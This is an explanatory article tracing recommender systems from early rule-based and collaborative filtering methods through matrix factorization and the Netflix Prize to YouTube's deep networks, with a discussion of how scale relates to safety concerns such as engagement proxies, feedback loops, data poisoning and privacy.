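# From rules and matrix factorization to large neural recommenders, and what growth did to their safety

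## What does a recommender system do, and what would make one unsafe?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders a few items for a user from a large collection. The items can be videos, posts, songs, news articles, products or advertisements. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (Raza, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes recommenders as information filters that predict a person's interests from their past behaviour and preferences or from the behaviour of similar people. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often has no query to work from and must choose what to show when someone opens an app.

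The largest recommenders fill feeds that billions of people open daily. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), on July 29, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Instagram had 2 billion daily users and Facebook had more than 2 billion. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives a company-wide total of 3.64 billion daily users for the third quarter, but that includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages. YouTube's share of television viewing in the United States was 14% in July 2026, according to *YouTube Extends Streaming Lead With 14% of TV Viewership in July* (Manfredi, 2026), and reached a record 15.8% in August, according to figures from the audience-measurement company Nielsen reported in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026). Recommendations account for only part of that viewing,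 because people also reach videos through search and subscriptions, but YouTube stated in 2021 that recommendations drive more of its viewing than either.

### One request through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to codepointer (2026), in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walkthrough of the code. The release makes the feed a convenient example. When a user opens it, the server first fetches a record of the user's recent activity, such as likes and replies.

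The next step is retrieval, the search for candidates. X (2026) draws them from the accounts that the user follows and from everyone else on the platform. Posts from followed accounts are easy to look up. The system searches the rest by comparing embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that each stand for a user or an item. Training adjusts the numbers so that a user's list is close to the lists of posts that the user is likely to respond to. The system can then find candidates by looking for posts whose lists are near the user's, which a computer can do quickly across a huge collection. According to Mintlify's *x algorithm*, a guide to the code, retrieval narrows millions of posts to thousands.

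The software then attaches details to each candidate, such as its author and the length of any video. According to Wallaroo Media's *The X Algorithm Explained* (2026), it next filters out duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and posts by authors the user has blocked.

Ranking takes more computation per post, which is why the system does it only for the survivors. X uses a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a sequence and learns which of its elements bear on which others. Engineers adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model from the company xAI. For each candidate it outputs a set of probabilities, one for each of more than 15 actions: that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, click on it and so on. The design stops candidates from affecting one another inside the model, so a post's predictions do not depend on which other posts happen to be in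 the pool. A further step multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(\text{post}) = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid \text{user}, \text{post})$$

Here *a* runs over the actions and *w* is the weight that the company gives to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, so B ranks higher. If both count 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so a company can change what its feed promotes by changing the weights, without retraining the model.

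The software sorts the posts by score, takes the top ones, checks again that each is allowed to appear, and sends them to the phone. The user watches, likes, replies or scrolls past. The platform logs the response and uses it as training data. YouTube said in 2021 that its system learns every day from more than 80 billion such pieces of information.

Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, argues that these multi-stage pipelines are much harder to analyse as a whole than piece by piece. In X's feed, for example, a post that retrieval misses never reaches the ranking model, even if the model would have scored it highly, so an engineer who studies only the ranking model will not learn why the post didn't appear.

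### Signals, objectives and metrics

The log contains two kinds of evidence about what people like. An explicit rating is a judgement the user states, such as four stars for a film. An implicit signal is behaviour the platform treats as a judgement, such as a click, a purchase or twenty minutes of watching. Implicit signals are plentiful because users produce them without effort. Explicit ratings are scarcer and come from a skewed sample. The review article *Recommender Systems*, in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that people tend to rate what they love or hate and to try what they already expect to like. In one study it cites, ratings of songs assigned to listeners at random had a very different distribution from ratings of songs that listeners chose to rate. YouTube uses both kinds. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and has trained a model on their answers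 to predict how everyone else would have answered.

An objective is the quantity that engineers train a model, or set a feed, to maximize. A company would ideally maximize something like viewers' satisfaction, but nobody can measure that for every viewer and every video, so engineers usually use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Most proxies are forms of engagement, which means recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Clicks on YouTube show how a proxy can go wrong. A viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another and find only fans talking in their bedrooms, and every click would count as a success. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012 for this reason.

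Engineers can start judging a new version of a system with offline metrics, which score a model on stored data. They hide some ratings, have the model predict them, and measure the error. If a viewer gave a film four stars and the model predicted 3.5, the error is half a star. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but *Communications of the ACM*'s reviewers point out weaknesses. The tests only measure how well a model predicts past ratings. The most common error measure also treats all items alike, although it hardly matters whether a film the system will never show deserved one star or two.

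Online metrics come from live users. In an A/B test, the company assigns people at random to two versions and compares what they do. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia opinion that decided an antitrust case in Meta's favour, gives an example. Facebook withheld all ads from a small group of users, and they spent 7% more time on the platform. Because the groups otherwise match, a test like this can show that the change caused the difference, but only for outcomes the company records. The increase in time spent doesn't show whether users were more satisfied.

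The feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that then becomes training data, complicates both kinds of metric. If someone watches two chess videos, the system offers more chess, the person watches some of it, and the log now looks like a chess fan's. It contains nothing about the gardening videos the same person might have preferred, because the feed never offered any. The system may simply have missed an interest in gardening, or weeks of chess may have created a real taste for it, and the log would look the same in either case. Krauth notes that the loop also runs through the people who make the content, who adapt what they produce to whatever the algorithm appears to reward because exposure often brings money.

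### Five questions about safety

A recommender's safety profile is the set of ways it can cause harm, along with how likely, severe and correctable each one is. Answering five questions reveals most of it.

1. What goal does the system pursue? The company's stated aim and the quantity in the formula may differ. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer questioned the YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow about the company's former target of a billion viewing hours a day. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," Goodrow answered, in the report that Dawn carried, and said that the design aims to give people the most value. To settle such a dispute one would need to see the training targets, the weights and the rules that override them. YouTube does have such rules. It will not knowingly promote a flat-earth video, even to viewers who say that they were very satisfied with it.

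2. How far can it influence users? Part of the answer is how much of what people see passes through the system. On TikTok, according to the court, more than 70% of users' time goes to the feed that the algorithm assembles. The harder part is how much those choices alter what people do, believe or want. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, call it extremely difficult to separate the algorithm's influence from users' own intentions without an experiment. Someone who watches angry political videos may have gone looking for them.

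3. Can people understand and correct it? "People" here covers users, the company's own engineers, and regulators or researchers outside. Users have some controls. YouTube lets them clear or pause their watch history and remove single videos from it, and Instagram now accepts written requests about what to show. Whether the feed then changes in the way the user meant is a separate matter. For engineers and regulators the trouble is that no one wrote the rule that put a given video first. YouTube itself says that transparency is not as simple as publishing a formula.

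4. Can outsiders attack it? A recommender learns from behaviour, and anyone with an account can behave. A person who controls a thousand false accounts can have them all watch, like and follow the same things, and so write false evidence into the training data. The name for this is data poisoning. Its purpose may be to push a product up, to bury a rival's, or to spread a political message. Ordinary creators who tune their titles to the algorithm are doing something milder along the same lines, and it is not always obvious where tuning ends and attack begins.

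5. What does it reveal about its users? The system needs a detailed record of each person to work at all. The court found that Meta tracks how often each user clicks on ads and whether ads make that user spend less time on the app, and sets the number of ads person by person. A thief or a careless employee might expose such records directly. Recommendations can also give something away on their own, as anyone knows who has glanced at a relative's YouTube homepage, and a trained model may retain traces of the data that went into it.

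The same change can make a recommender better on one question and worse on another. Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, came partly from a new architecture that uses more of each user's history. Using more history probably makes the feed more relevant, but it also gives Meta a reason to keep more of it.

### Growth of the model and growth of everything around it

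Recommenders became much larger and complaints about them became much louder, but this does not by itself show that the first caused the second. As an example of the growth, Zuckerberg spoke in October 2025 of "three giant transformers" that run recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and ads, and said that the company was working to combine them into one (Meta, 2025). By mid-2026 Meta was also using a large language model to extract the topic and tone of every public Reels and feed post on Instagram for use in ranking.

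But over the same years, the training data, the number of users and the share of viewing that the system chooses all grew. Almost 850 million people a month used Facebook at the end of 2011, and more than 3 billion do now. Facebook and Instagram used to show mainly posts by friends. In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. Most of the rest went to short videos by strangers, which an algorithm picks. The share of Instagram time spent on Reels more than tripled between early 2023 and early 2025.

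The court attributed this shift to better AI and five other causes. Smartphone ownership in the United States rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Friend lists filled with people users no longer cared to hear from. TikTok arrived in 2018, and Meta copied it. Social norms turned against posting in public, which left fewer friends' posts to show. The judge did not measure how much each cause contributed, because the antitrust case did not require it. The opinion does establish that other causes would have favored much of the change even if recommendation models had not improved.

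A rough accounting identity helps to keep these things apart:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{users} \times \text{hours per user} \times \text{share the system chooses} \times \text{harm per chosen hour}$$

Going from 850 million users to 3 billion multiplies total harm by about 3.5 if the other three terms stay fixed. This applies even to an old, small model, and the total good it does would grow by the same factor.

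The terms are not independent, which makes the accounting difficult. Meta reported in July 2026 that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, and attributed most of the growth to better recommendations. If that is right, a better model can raise total harm by adding hours, without making any single hour worse. An analyst who holds hours constant will miss this effect. Crediting the model with every added hour would overstate it, because phones, networks and competition from TikTok also affect usage.

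Harm per chosen hour can also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender's size. In 2019 YouTube began to demote borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. By YouTube's own figures, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%. This drop came from a new policy, which YouTube applied using additional models trained on human raters' judgements.

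Lawsuits do not separate the causes either. In August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. The terms that Veiga lists would keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. These terms cover who uses the apps and with which settings, and they don't show whether a smaller model with the same objective and audience would have done less harm.

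To find out how a recommender's size affects its users, a platform would have to train a small and a large model on the same data for the same objective, show each to randomly chosen users over the same months, and measure something closer to users' welfare than watch time. Outside researchers can rarely arrange this. Krauth explains that the platforms are closed, and that an experiment requires several engineering teams and may lose the company revenue. Most available evidence instead compares different systems at different times with different audiences.

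## How did recommenders work before deep learning?

The first recommenders were small enough for one person to understand completely, so they are a useful baseline for judging the effects of growth. Between 1979 and about 2010, designers gradually replaced work done by people with methods that learned from data. At first, a programmer wrote down the kinds of people there were and what each kind liked to read, but by the end of this period a program could work out its own descriptions of half a million people from their film ratings.

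### Grundy's stereotypes

Elaine Rich, of the University of Texas at Austin, built Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels, and described it in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). A new user typed in a name and a few words of self-description, such as "humorous" or "adventurous". Rich had linked each word in Grundy's vocabulary to one or more stereotypes, which were lists of traits, each with a value from −5 to 5 and a confidence out of 1,000. In the "sports person" stereotype, love of thrills had a value of 5 with a confidence of 700, and romance had a value of −5 with a confidence of 500. When two stereotypes disagreed about a user, Grundy took an average weighted by confidence. If one put romance at −5 with confidence 500 and another put it at 3 with confidence 700, the result would be about −0.3.

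Grundy picked one of the user's strong traits at random, gathered books that suited it, and suggested the one closest to the rest of the profile. In Rich's sample session, a man described himself as Jewish, among other things. From that word, Grundy inferred that he had liberal politics and an interest in religion, and it suggested a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he turned it down, Grundy asked him about each of its reasons for the choice until it reached the interest in religion. He had no such interest, so the program corrected the profile.

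Grundy's inferences were crude but traceable. The system stored the reason for every entry in a profile, so a programmer who disliked a suggestion could find the rule behind it and change it.

Grundy did learn a little, by slightly adjusting a stereotype's numbers when a user's answers agreed or disagreed with it. Its stereotype of men began with a strong taste for fast plots and suspense. Both values fell during the trial because the men who used Grundy were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels and classics. Grundy could not create a new stereotype or a new trait. Rich wrote the original stereotypes with almost no data, and warned against leaving a system permanently with its designer's prejudices.

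Twenty-three people tried the program and said that 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%) sounded good, compared with 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). The random books also came with randomly chosen descriptions, so some of the gap may reflect the descriptions rather than the choice of books. The users gave these opinions before reading the books.

### Tapestry's filters

Rules about kinds of people require someone to define those kinds. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) describes Tapestry, a system that took a different approach to handling the large volume of email at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Tapestry let each user write filters that searched all incoming messages and news articles. A filter could test the text, such as whether the subject line contained a certain word. It could also test how other people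 had reacted. For example, a user who had no time to read a technical newsgroup could ask for every article to which Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied, knowing that those three read everything and answered only the interesting ones.

Goldberg and colleagues called this collaborative filtering, meaning that people helped one another by recording their reactions. The program did not learn or predict anything. Users had to specify the topic, the people to trust and the exact condition for delivery.

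A Tapestry filter could follow a user's request exactly and still deliver messages the user didn't want. Because reactions arrive after the message does, Tapestry ran its filters repeatedly and delivered any message that matched at any moment. A user who asked for messages without a reply would therefore receive every message, since no message has a reply when it first arrives. The solution was to ask for messages more than two weeks old without a reply.

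Such mistakes were easy to find because Tapestry added a line to each delivered message naming the filter that had selected it. The reader could then revise that filter. But readers had to know whose judgement to trust, and only a small number of researchers used the system.

### GroupLens and user neighbourhoods

With GroupLens, readers no longer needed to know one another. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built it for Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards with more than 8,000 groups. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, under a pseudonym if they liked, and the program used the ratings to automatically identify who tended to agree with whom.

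For each pair of readers it calculated a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, over the articles both had rated. A value of 1 means that their ratings rise and fall together, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one likes what the other dislikes. To predict reader *u*'s rating of article *i*, GroupLens started from *u*'s average and adjusted it by the other readers' opinions, weighted by their correlations *s* with *u*:

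$$\hat r_{ui} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v s_{uv}\,(r_{vi} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |s_{uv}|}$$

In an invented example, a reader's average rating is 3. One neighbour has a correlation of 1 with the reader and rated the article 2 points above her average. Another has a correlation of −0.5 and rated it 1 point below his. The adjustment is (1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1)) / 1.5, or about 1.67, so the predicted rating is about 4.67. The second neighbour's low rating raises the prediction because he and the reader usually disagree.

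Here people specified the rating scale, the formula and the newsgroups within which to compare readers, and the program learned the weights. It used neither an article's text nor a description of its subject, so it could not make predictions about an article that no one had rated. Four people who tried an early version in Minnesota noticed a start-up period before its predictions became useful.

Resnick and colleagues' method consisted of one correlation formula, but they already had two concerns about what the feedback loop would do to users. They noticed that an article the first few readers rate too highly will attract others who bring the score down, while one rated too low may never be opened by the people who would have liked it. They also asked whether readers who saw only what like-minded people recommended would split into isolated "tribes".

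The same loop makes stored ratings a biased test of any rival algorithm, so Resnick and colleagues planned to have every participant in the next trial rate every article in a training set. A small group of volunteers can do this, but no one can rate everything on a service with millions of items.

### Amazon's item-to-item method

Searching for users with similar tastes became too slow for a large shop. By 2003 Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products, and its pages needed recommendations within half a second. Comparing a visitor with every other customer in that time was impractical, and comparing them with a random sample gave worse matches.

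*Amazon.com Recommendations*, by Linden, Smith and York, describes the company's solution, which was to compare products instead of people. Ahead of time, a program goes through each product, looks up everyone who bought it, and counts what else they bought. It uses these counts to build a table of similar items. When a customer arrives, the system looks up the items similar to each past purchase, combines the lists, and shows the strongest candidates. The time this lookup takes depends on how many things the customer has bought, and hardly at all on the size of the shop.

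A raw count of joint purchases would be a poor measure of similarity, because bestsellers turn up in everyone's history. One common correction, which Linden and colleagues give, is the cosine:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{\text{customers who bought both}}{\sqrt{\text{buyers of } A \times \text{buyers of } B}}$$

Suppose 100 people bought a book on beekeeping. Of these, 40 also bought a smoker for calming bees, and 60 also bought a bestselling novel. In all, 400 people bought the smoker and 10,000 bought the novel. The book's similarity is 40/200, or 0.2, to the smoker and 60/1,000, or 0.06, to the novel. The smoker ranks higher, although fewer of the book's buyers bought it.

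People chose the similarity measure, and getting it right took years. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, the company measured whether buyers of A were more likely to buy B than the average customer was. But people who buy a lot are more likely to have bought A, and almost anything else too. Say the average customer makes 10 purchases and one purchase in 500 is of B, so that about 2% of customers own B. If buyers of A make 50 purchases each, nearly 10% of them will own B even if the two products are unrelated. Amazon's engineers eventually corrected for how much each person bought, and Brent Smith, one of the method's inventors, called the result a large improvement.

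A single written formula governed the whole system, so the engineers could find the mistake by thinking about it. The method had already been in use for six years when the 2003 article appeared, yet the mistake went unnoticed for several more. Customers could also inspect the results, because Amazon let them see which purchases a recommendation was based on and rate those purchases.

### Matrix factorization

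Neighbourhood methods use ratings directly, while matrix factorization uses them to learn a short list of numbers describing each user and each item. Matrix factorization became the standard method of the late 2000s. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the usual form of the method.

Film ratings can be laid out in a grid with a row for each user, a column for each film and a rating in each cell where the user has rated the film. Almost all the cells are empty, and the task is to predict the missing ratings. The simplest guess for every cell is the overall mean, μ. But some films are better liked than others and some users are harsher than others, so it helps to add a bias for each film and each user. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the mean is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the mean, and a critical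 viewer called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less, so the estimate for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9 stars.

This estimate leaves out whether Joe likes this sort of film. To capture that, the model gives each user a vector *p*, which is a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and each film a vector *q* of the same length. These are embeddings, like those in X's feed. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product, which is high when the film is strong in the qualities the user likes. The full prediction for user *u* and item *i* is:

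$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Matrix factorization gets its name because it approximates one huge matrix, the grid of users and films, by the product of two much thinner ones. Each cell is filled by the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector. For 480,000 users and 17,770 films, the grid has about 8.5 billion cells. With 50 numbers for each user and film, the vectors contain about 25 million numbers.

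No one tells the model what the numbers should be. The Internet radio service Pandora paid trained analysts to score every song on hundreds of musical qualities. Matrix factorization instead starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to fit the known ratings. It minimizes:

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\right)$$

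The first part is the squared error, added up over the ratings in the training data. Earlier systems first filled the empty cells with guesses, which took a lot of computation and could distort the data. The second part is regularization, a penalty on large values of the model's adjustable numbers. A user who has rated 3 films has far more of these numbers than ratings, so without a penalty the model could match those 3 ratings perfectly but predict the fourth badly. Engineers choose λ, the strength of the penalty, by testing several values on ratings held out of training.

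Koren and colleagues describe two ways to find the minimum. One holds all the film vectors fixed while it solves for the user vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. The other, stochastic gradient descent, takes one rating at a time and moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Write *e* for the error, the true rating minus the prediction. The slope of the loss with respect to the user's vector is −2*eq* + 2λ*p*. Moving a small step γ against the slope, and absorbing the factor of 2 into the step, gives:

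$$p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e\,q_i - \lambda\,p_u)$$

The rule for the item's vector is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged.

Take a mean of 3.5, a user bias of +0.2, an item bias of −0.1, a user vector of (1.0, 0.5) and an item vector of (0.8, −0.2). The dot product is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2), or 0.7, so the prediction is 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 4.3. If the user actually gave the film 5 stars, the error is 0.7. With a step of 0.1 and λ of 0.02, the user's numbers become:

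$$1.0 + 0.1\,(0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.02 \times 1.0) = 1.054$$
$$0.5 + 0.1\,(0.7 \times (-0.2) - 0.02 \times 0.5) = 0.485$$

The user liked the film more than the model predicted, so the first number rises because the film is strong in the first quality, and the second falls because the film is slightly negative in the second. If the same step also updates the film's vector and both biases, the prediction for this film rises from 4.3 to about 4.58. Training repeats this many times for every rating in the data.

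Sometimes people can tell what the learned numbers mean. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the strongest dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads. The next ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. These labels are the researchers' interpretations of a chart, and other dimensions may have no clear interpretation. Nothing in the mathematics favours interpretable dimensions, because rotating all the user and film vectors together changes the numbers but leaves every prediction the same.

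Factorization models are less transparent than Grundy. A programmer could delete Grundy's rule that led from "Jewish" to "liberal", but a factorization model may learn something equivalent from ratings and spread it over 50 numbers, with no entry for religion or politics to delete.

The basic formula could be extended, but a person had to think of each effect and write a term for it. Koren and colleagues show how to include purchases and browsing, which help with users who have rated few items. They let biases and tastes change over time, since a fan of thrillers may turn to crime dramas a year later. They also give less weight to doubtful evidence, such as a single viewing or ratings from people trying to skew a score.

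### The Netflix Prize

A contest made matrix factorization famous. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% better than its system, Cinematch. It released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,000 customers, according to lecture slides by Althoff (2019). Netflix had removed the names, but researchers later identified some of the customers anyway.

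Netflix scored predictions by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors could outweigh many small ones. Netflix held back about 3 million of its customers' most recent ratings and split them in half. It posted scores on one half to a public leaderboard and kept scores on the other half secret. The secret scores decided the winner, so a team could not win by tuning its model to the leaderboard.

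Cinematch's error was 0.9525 stars on the half of the test data that decided the prize, so winning required an error of about 0.857, just under a tenth of a star lower. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) calculates that Cinematch was only about 9.5% better than predicting each film's average rating for everyone. Personalization had therefore reduced Netflix's error by about a tenth of a star, and the prize required a further reduction of about the same size.

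More than 5,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, and none won until 2009. The winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was a merger of three teams and included Koren, Bell and Volinsky. It used an ensemble, a weighted combination of many models' predictions. Combining helps when models make different mistakes. If one predicts 0.4 stars too high and another 0.2 too low, their average is only 0.1 too high. An earlier entry by Koren and colleagues, which won an interim prize, had combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of matrix factorization.

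Netflix never deployed the final ensemble. Its engineers wrote on the company's blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of running it. They had deployed two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, a matrix factorization and a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a simple neural network with a single hidden layer. The engineers had to rebuild even these, because contestants had designed them for 100 million ratings and Netflix had more than 5 billion.

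Netflix's customers had also begun to stream films, so the company could see what they played, when, and whether they finished. Predicted star ratings became less important, and *Recommender Systems* reports that Netflix concluded there were much better guides to what people should watch. A viewer may give five stars to a harrowing documentary and still not want it on a Friday night. The contest had produced excellent predictions of ratings, but predicting ratings was only part of Netflix's problem, and larger models would not have changed that.

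### Factorization machines and many inputs

Matrix factorization has two inputs, a user and an item. Advertisers and streaming services also know the device, the hour, the last thing the person watched and much else. In 2010, computer scientist Steffen Rendle proposed the factorization machine as a general way to include such facts.

Every possible fact becomes an input *x* that is usually 1 if true and 0 if false. There is one input for each user, one for each film, one for each device and so on. Each input has a weight *w* of its own and also a vector *v*, and every pair of active inputs contributes the dot product of their vectors:

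$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j$$

If the only inputs are the user and the film, this is the matrix factorization formula, with *w* in place of the mean and biases. If the inputs also include the device, the hour and the last genre watched, there are five active inputs and ten pairs. The pair of device and film might capture that this film does well on phones, and the pair of user and last genre watched might capture that this user is easier to please after a comedy.

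The vectors matter because most pairs are rare. A model with a separate weight for each pair couldn't learn anything about westerns on phones if no one in the data had watched a western on a phone. A factorization machine could still make an estimate, because it would learn the vector for westerns from viewing on televisions and the vector for phones from viewing of other genres. It is also fast because it can total the pairs without listing them. It squares the sum of all the active vectors, which produces every pair twice plus each vector paired with itself, then subtracts the self-pairs and halves the rest. The work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

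People still had to choose the inputs. The hand-engineered feature, an input that a person designed, was where much of the skill now lay.

### What these models could not capture

Context was the first thing missing from the older methods. *Recommender Systems* gives the example of a restaurant in a northern city with ordinary food and a splendid terrace overlooking the harbour. It is a good suggestion in summer and a poor one in winter, but a grid of users and restaurants has only one cell for each pair, so it cannot separate the two seasons. Factorization machines could add the season as an input, but they could not use a fact that nobody had thought to record, or process the text of a review or a photograph of the terrace.

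The order of events was harder to model. Standard matrix factorization treats a user's history as an unordered set of ratings, so someone who has just finished the third episode of a series looks the same as someone who watched it two years ago. Letting tastes drift over time helps with gradual changes, and an engineer can add the last item watched as an input, but neither method captures what usually follows a sequence of fifty choices.

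An Amazon experiment in the mid-2010s suggests how much ignoring time could weaken recommendations. A team working on film recommendations for Prime Video trained a neural network to fill in the grid of customers and films. According to Amazon Science, the network did worse than a plain list of the most popular rentals of the previous two weeks. The team then sorted the data by date and trained the network to predict what customers would watch in the next week or two. The team measured whether a customer watched at least one of the top six suggestions, and on this measure the network now beat the item-to-item method two to one. Both versions used the same type of network, so the improvement came from sorting the data and changing the prediction task, and did not require a larger model.

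Even factorization machines, which in their usual form model inputs only in pairs, could not capture patterns that depend on three or more inputs together. For example, a parent and a child might share an account. On weekdays the parent watches horror films on the phone while the child uses the television, and at weekends they swap devices. Horror is then equally popular on both devices, and equally popular on weekdays and at weekends, so predicting what to show requires device, day and genre together. An engineer who suspected this pattern could add an input for "phone on a weekday", but there are millions of possible combinations, and nobody will think of most of the useful ones.

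All this limited accuracy, and probably influence over users too, because a model that represents two situations identically must make the same prediction in both. A system that gives a horror film the same score at noon and at midnight cannot learn that a user will keep watching if it appears at midnight, and one that ignores order cannot learn which video tends to lead to three more. The products around the models mattered as well. GroupLens put a score beside each headline and left the reader to choose, and a DVD took days to arrive, so neither produced the rapid stream of reactions that a modern feed learns from.

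Simple methods could still have a large effect on what people saw. *Recommender Systems* reports that Netflix has attributed at least 75% of its downloads and rentals to its recommender. That share depends on both how good the recommendations are and how much of the screen they fill. A factorization model can also amplify a taste if engineers retrain it on the choices it has prompted, even if it doesn't model context or sequence.

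## Why did deep networks replace matrix factorization, and were they better from the start?

Between 2016 and 2019 Google, Alibaba and Facebook published designs for recommenders built on deep neural networks. These networks could use inputs that matrix factorization could not, and they learned combinations of inputs that engineers had previously written by hand. Google and Alibaba measured gains on live users. Over the same years, academic researchers published many neural methods for factorization's original task, predicting people's choices from a record of everyone's past choices. When other researchers retested a sample of these methods, most performed worse than older, simpler ones.

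### What a hidden layer adds

A deep recommender model passes embeddings and other inputs through several layers of small calculating units, called hidden layers, before it produces a prediction. In the most common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b)$$

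A factorization machine could not model the household in which a parent watches horror films on the phone on weekdays and on the television at weekends. One unit can detect the weekday pattern from three inputs, which equal 1 when the device is a phone, the day is a weekday and the film is horror, respectively. If the weights are all 1 and the constant is −2, the unit outputs 1 when all three are true and 0 otherwise. A second unit can detect the combination of television, weekend and horror in the same way. Training sets the weights, so no engineer has to think of either combination. Real layers have hundreds of units and mostly receive embeddings instead of yes-or-no facts, so it is seldom obvious what a given unit responds to.

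### YouTube's two networks

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described one network for retrieval and another for ranking. The retrieval network replaced a matrix factorization, according to *Covington 2016*, a set of notes on the paper. Downes, in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, gives the scale as about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and hundreds of billions of training examples. A factorization of the Netflix Prize ratings with 50 numbers for each user and each film has about 25 million parameters.

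The retrieval network predicts which of millions of videos a person will watch next. It combines the embeddings of the videos in the person's history into one vector, adds facts such as the country, and passes everything through hidden layers. The output is a vector for the user, ψ(*x*), where *x* stands for all the inputs. Every video *j* has a learned vector *V* of its own, and Google's *Deep neural network models*, a teaching page, gives the formula that turns their dot products into probabilities:

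$$\hat p_j = \frac{\exp(\psi(x)\cdot V_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\psi(x)\cdot V_k)}$$

With only three videos and dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Google presents this kind of model as a generalization of matrix factorization. Both store a vector for each video. Factorization also stores one for each user, while the network calculates the user's vector from whatever data it receives about that person. It can therefore serve someone who joined after training ended, as long as there is some history to work from. The network still scores videos with a dot product, so the system can quickly find those whose vectors best match the user's. Retrieval sends a few hundred of them to the next stage, according to del Río's lecture slides, *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations* (2016).

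YouTube's engineers gave the network an input that factorization had lacked, the age of each training example. Without it, a model trained on several weeks of logs tends to learn a video's average popularity over those weeks, even though interest in a new video often peaks within days. For live recommendations, they set the age to zero so that the predictions were for the present.

The ranking network scores the few hundred remaining videos. It aims to maximize expected watch time per showing rather than the chance of a click, because clicks favour deceptive titles, as *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains. To do this, the engineers weighted each clicked video in the training data by the time watched and gave each ignored video a weight of one. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks and 100 minutes of watching. The model then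 learns odds of 100 to 980, or about 0.102, which is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per showing. The approximation works because most showings don't lead to a click.

YouTube's engineers also tested the hidden layers separately from the inputs. They took pairs of videos shown to the same user, one watched and one ignored, and measured the share of watch time in pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order. The share was 41.6% with no hidden layer and 35.8% with one layer of 1,024 units. Wider and deeper networks did better, and the network also beat linear and tree-based ranking models, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). These tests all used stored data. Covington and Adams called the improvements from deep learning dramatic but did not publish a percentage for live users.

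YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012, before it adopted the deep network, so the network did not introduce the focus on watch time, whatever that focus did to viewers.

### Google's Wide & Deep model

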